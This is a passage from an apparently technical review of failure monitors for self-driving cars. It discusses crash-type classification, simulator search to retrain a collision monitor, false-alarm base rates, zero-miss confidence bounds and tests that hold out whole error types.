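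Gupta and colleagues call the separate collection out-of-distribution, but they don't show that its crashes were new types. Rear-end collisions and unsafe lane changes probably occur in any large set of crash videos. The test does show that the monitor with the list performs better on different footage than the trained classifier, which lost 40 points. The prompt also names the types, so the monitor doesn't detect them without prior examples.

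One step in the method deals with new types of failure. The system marks any failure that fits none of the groups as an outlier, and engineers can use the outliers to extend the list. This happens after the crash, so it can only help with later ones. It also relies on the written causes, which were often wrong where the researchers could check them. For robot-arm failures that experts had explained, a language model judged that the written causes matched the experts' explanations in 76% of simulated cases and 57% of real ones.

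### Searching a simulator for the monitor's mistakes

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) uses simulation to find and correct a collision monitor's mistakes, rather than waiting for failures on the road. The monitor is a small neural network that reads the messages between the modules of Baidu's Apollo and estimates the risk of a collision within three seconds. A search program looks for simulated drives on which the monitor's estimates are most wrong. It makes small changes to drives that exposed mistakes, runs the new versions, adds the results to the training data and retrains the monitor.

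The tests covered two situations. In one, vehicles cut in or brake on a highway, and 20 adjustable settings determine their positions, speeds and timing. In the other, which has 10 settings, the car crosses an intersection among turning and crossing traffic. The table shows the share of dangerous moments that each monitor flagged, with thresholds set to a target of false alarms in 5% of safe moments.

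| Monitor | Highway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder trained only on drives without collisions | 11.1% | 23.4% |
| EvoEye before the search | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| EvoEye after six hours of random extra drives | 42.6% | 69.5% |
| EvoEye after six hours of targeted search | 56.4% | 75.0% |

The autoencoder read the same messages as EvoEye, so the large gap between them suggests that examples of collisions can help a monitor a lot. The targeted search added 7.5 points on the highway and 10.2 at the intersection. Cheng and colleagues also looked at the dangerous moments that the original monitor had missed. After the search, the monitor flagged 31.2% of these on the highway and 47.9% at the intersection, compared with 13.5% and 38.8% after random extra drives.

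These gains are real, but they were shown only on new instances of known types of error. The initial training data, the search and the test all used the same two situations with different settings. A harder test would train and search only on highway cut-ins, then run the monitor at the intersection. Even that test would cover only collisions, so a car that passed a stopped school bus without hitting anyone would count as safe.

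The results also show that false alarms can add up over a drive even when the rate per moment is low. Before the search, the monitor raised at least one alarm in all 25 highway drives that ended in a collision. Its precision per drive was only 37.3%, because it also raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 drives that ended safely.

### One real alarm in 1,550

On real roads, anomalies are far rarer than in any of these tests. With one anomaly in 1,000 clips, the monitor by Adejumo and colleagues would already raise roughly 150 false alarms for every true one. In general, if *p* is the share of clips that contain an anomaly, the share of alarms that are real is

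*rp* / ( *rp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*) )

where *r* is the recall and *s* the specificity. With that monitor's recall of 0.773 and specificity of 0.880, and one anomaly in 10,000 clips, only about one alarm in 1,550 would be real. With five-second clips, the car would get a false alarm every 42 seconds on average.

This calculation uses a false-alarm rate that may not apply to ordinary driving. The normal clips in the study showed correct responses to odd scenes, such as a car driving on past a printed stop sign. Adejumo and colleagues did not measure how often the monitor raises a false alarm on an uneventful road, where the rate could be much lower because the right action is usually obvious.

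The false alarm rate would have to be far lower. For even one alarm in ten to be real, the monitor could raise a false alarm on no more than about 0.07% of normal clips, or once in two hours of driving. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the car does after an alarm. A driver would hardly notice if the car slowed slightly every two hours, but an emergency stop that often would be dangerous.

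### What a test without misses can prove

Engineers can measure the false-alarm rate fairly cheaply, because ordinary driving is easy to record. The miss rate is harder to establish, since every trial requires an error. Suppose a monitor misses a share *q* of errors of some kind. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a miss is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

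After *n* trials without a miss, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of printed stop signs, the engineer needs about 300 trials with them and no misses. Betschinske and colleagues used the same reasoning to calculate their figure of 300 million kilometres of test driving.

Trials used to estimate a miss rate must be independent. A hundred video frames from one approach to a billboard are closer to one trial than to a hundred. The language-model monitor by Elhafsi and colleagues caught all 15 strange objects in its simulated drives. If those count as 15 independent trials, the true miss rate could still be as high as 18%. The objects were of only five kinds, so the real uncertainty is greater.

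The bound also applies only to the mixture of errors that the engineer sampled. Three hundred successes with printed stop signs provide no bound for fire hoses. If 290 of the trials used billboards and 10 used hoses, the overall bound would still be 1%, but the bound for hoses alone would be 26%.

### Holding out whole types of error

Researchers must exclude entire types of error from a monitor's training data, not just individual clips, to test whether it can catch new types. Adejumo and colleagues trained a monitor that did well on new clips of familiar scenes but much worse on new groups of scenes.

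A good test would start with a list of error types that differ in the facts needed to recognise them, such as pictures of road users, signals carried as cargo, flat hazards on the road, and objects with impossible motion. In each round, the researchers would remove one type from everything that went into the monitor, including the training clips, the rules, the prompt, the detector's vocabulary and the data used to set the threshold. They would also have to remove close relatives of that type. If the monitor still had examples of stop signs pictured on bus shelters, a stop sign pictured on a billboard would only be a new instance of a familiar error type.

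They would then freeze the monitor and run it on three sets of recordings: errors of the removed type, similar scenes in which the car behaved correctly, and many hours of ordinary driving. In the next round they would restore that type and remove another. Someone other than the monitor's designers should choose the types, since designers tend to think of errors that their own rules cover.

The researchers should report results separately for each type, because an average can hide a type that the monitor never catches. They should also record the perception system's output for each missed scene. If the ladder was missing from the description, they could add it by hand and run the monitor again. An alarm on the second run would mean that the monitor failed because the ladder was missing from its input, so better rules or a better language model would not have helped.

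None of the three learning systems has been tested this way. Gupta and colleagues could run such a test with little extra work by deleting a group such as unsafe lane changes from the list, rebuilding the list from the remaining videos, and testing the monitor on the deleted group.

If a monitor handled 20 held-out types of error without a failure, the formula above would suggest that it fails on fewer than about 14% of all types. But the formula assumes that the 20 were drawn at random from all the types that can occur on the road. In practice, the list includes only types that have already happened or that someone has thought of, and those are probably easier to represent. A manufacturer could come closer to a random draw by freezing a copy of its monitor and testing it on every new type of failure its fleet reports over the following year.
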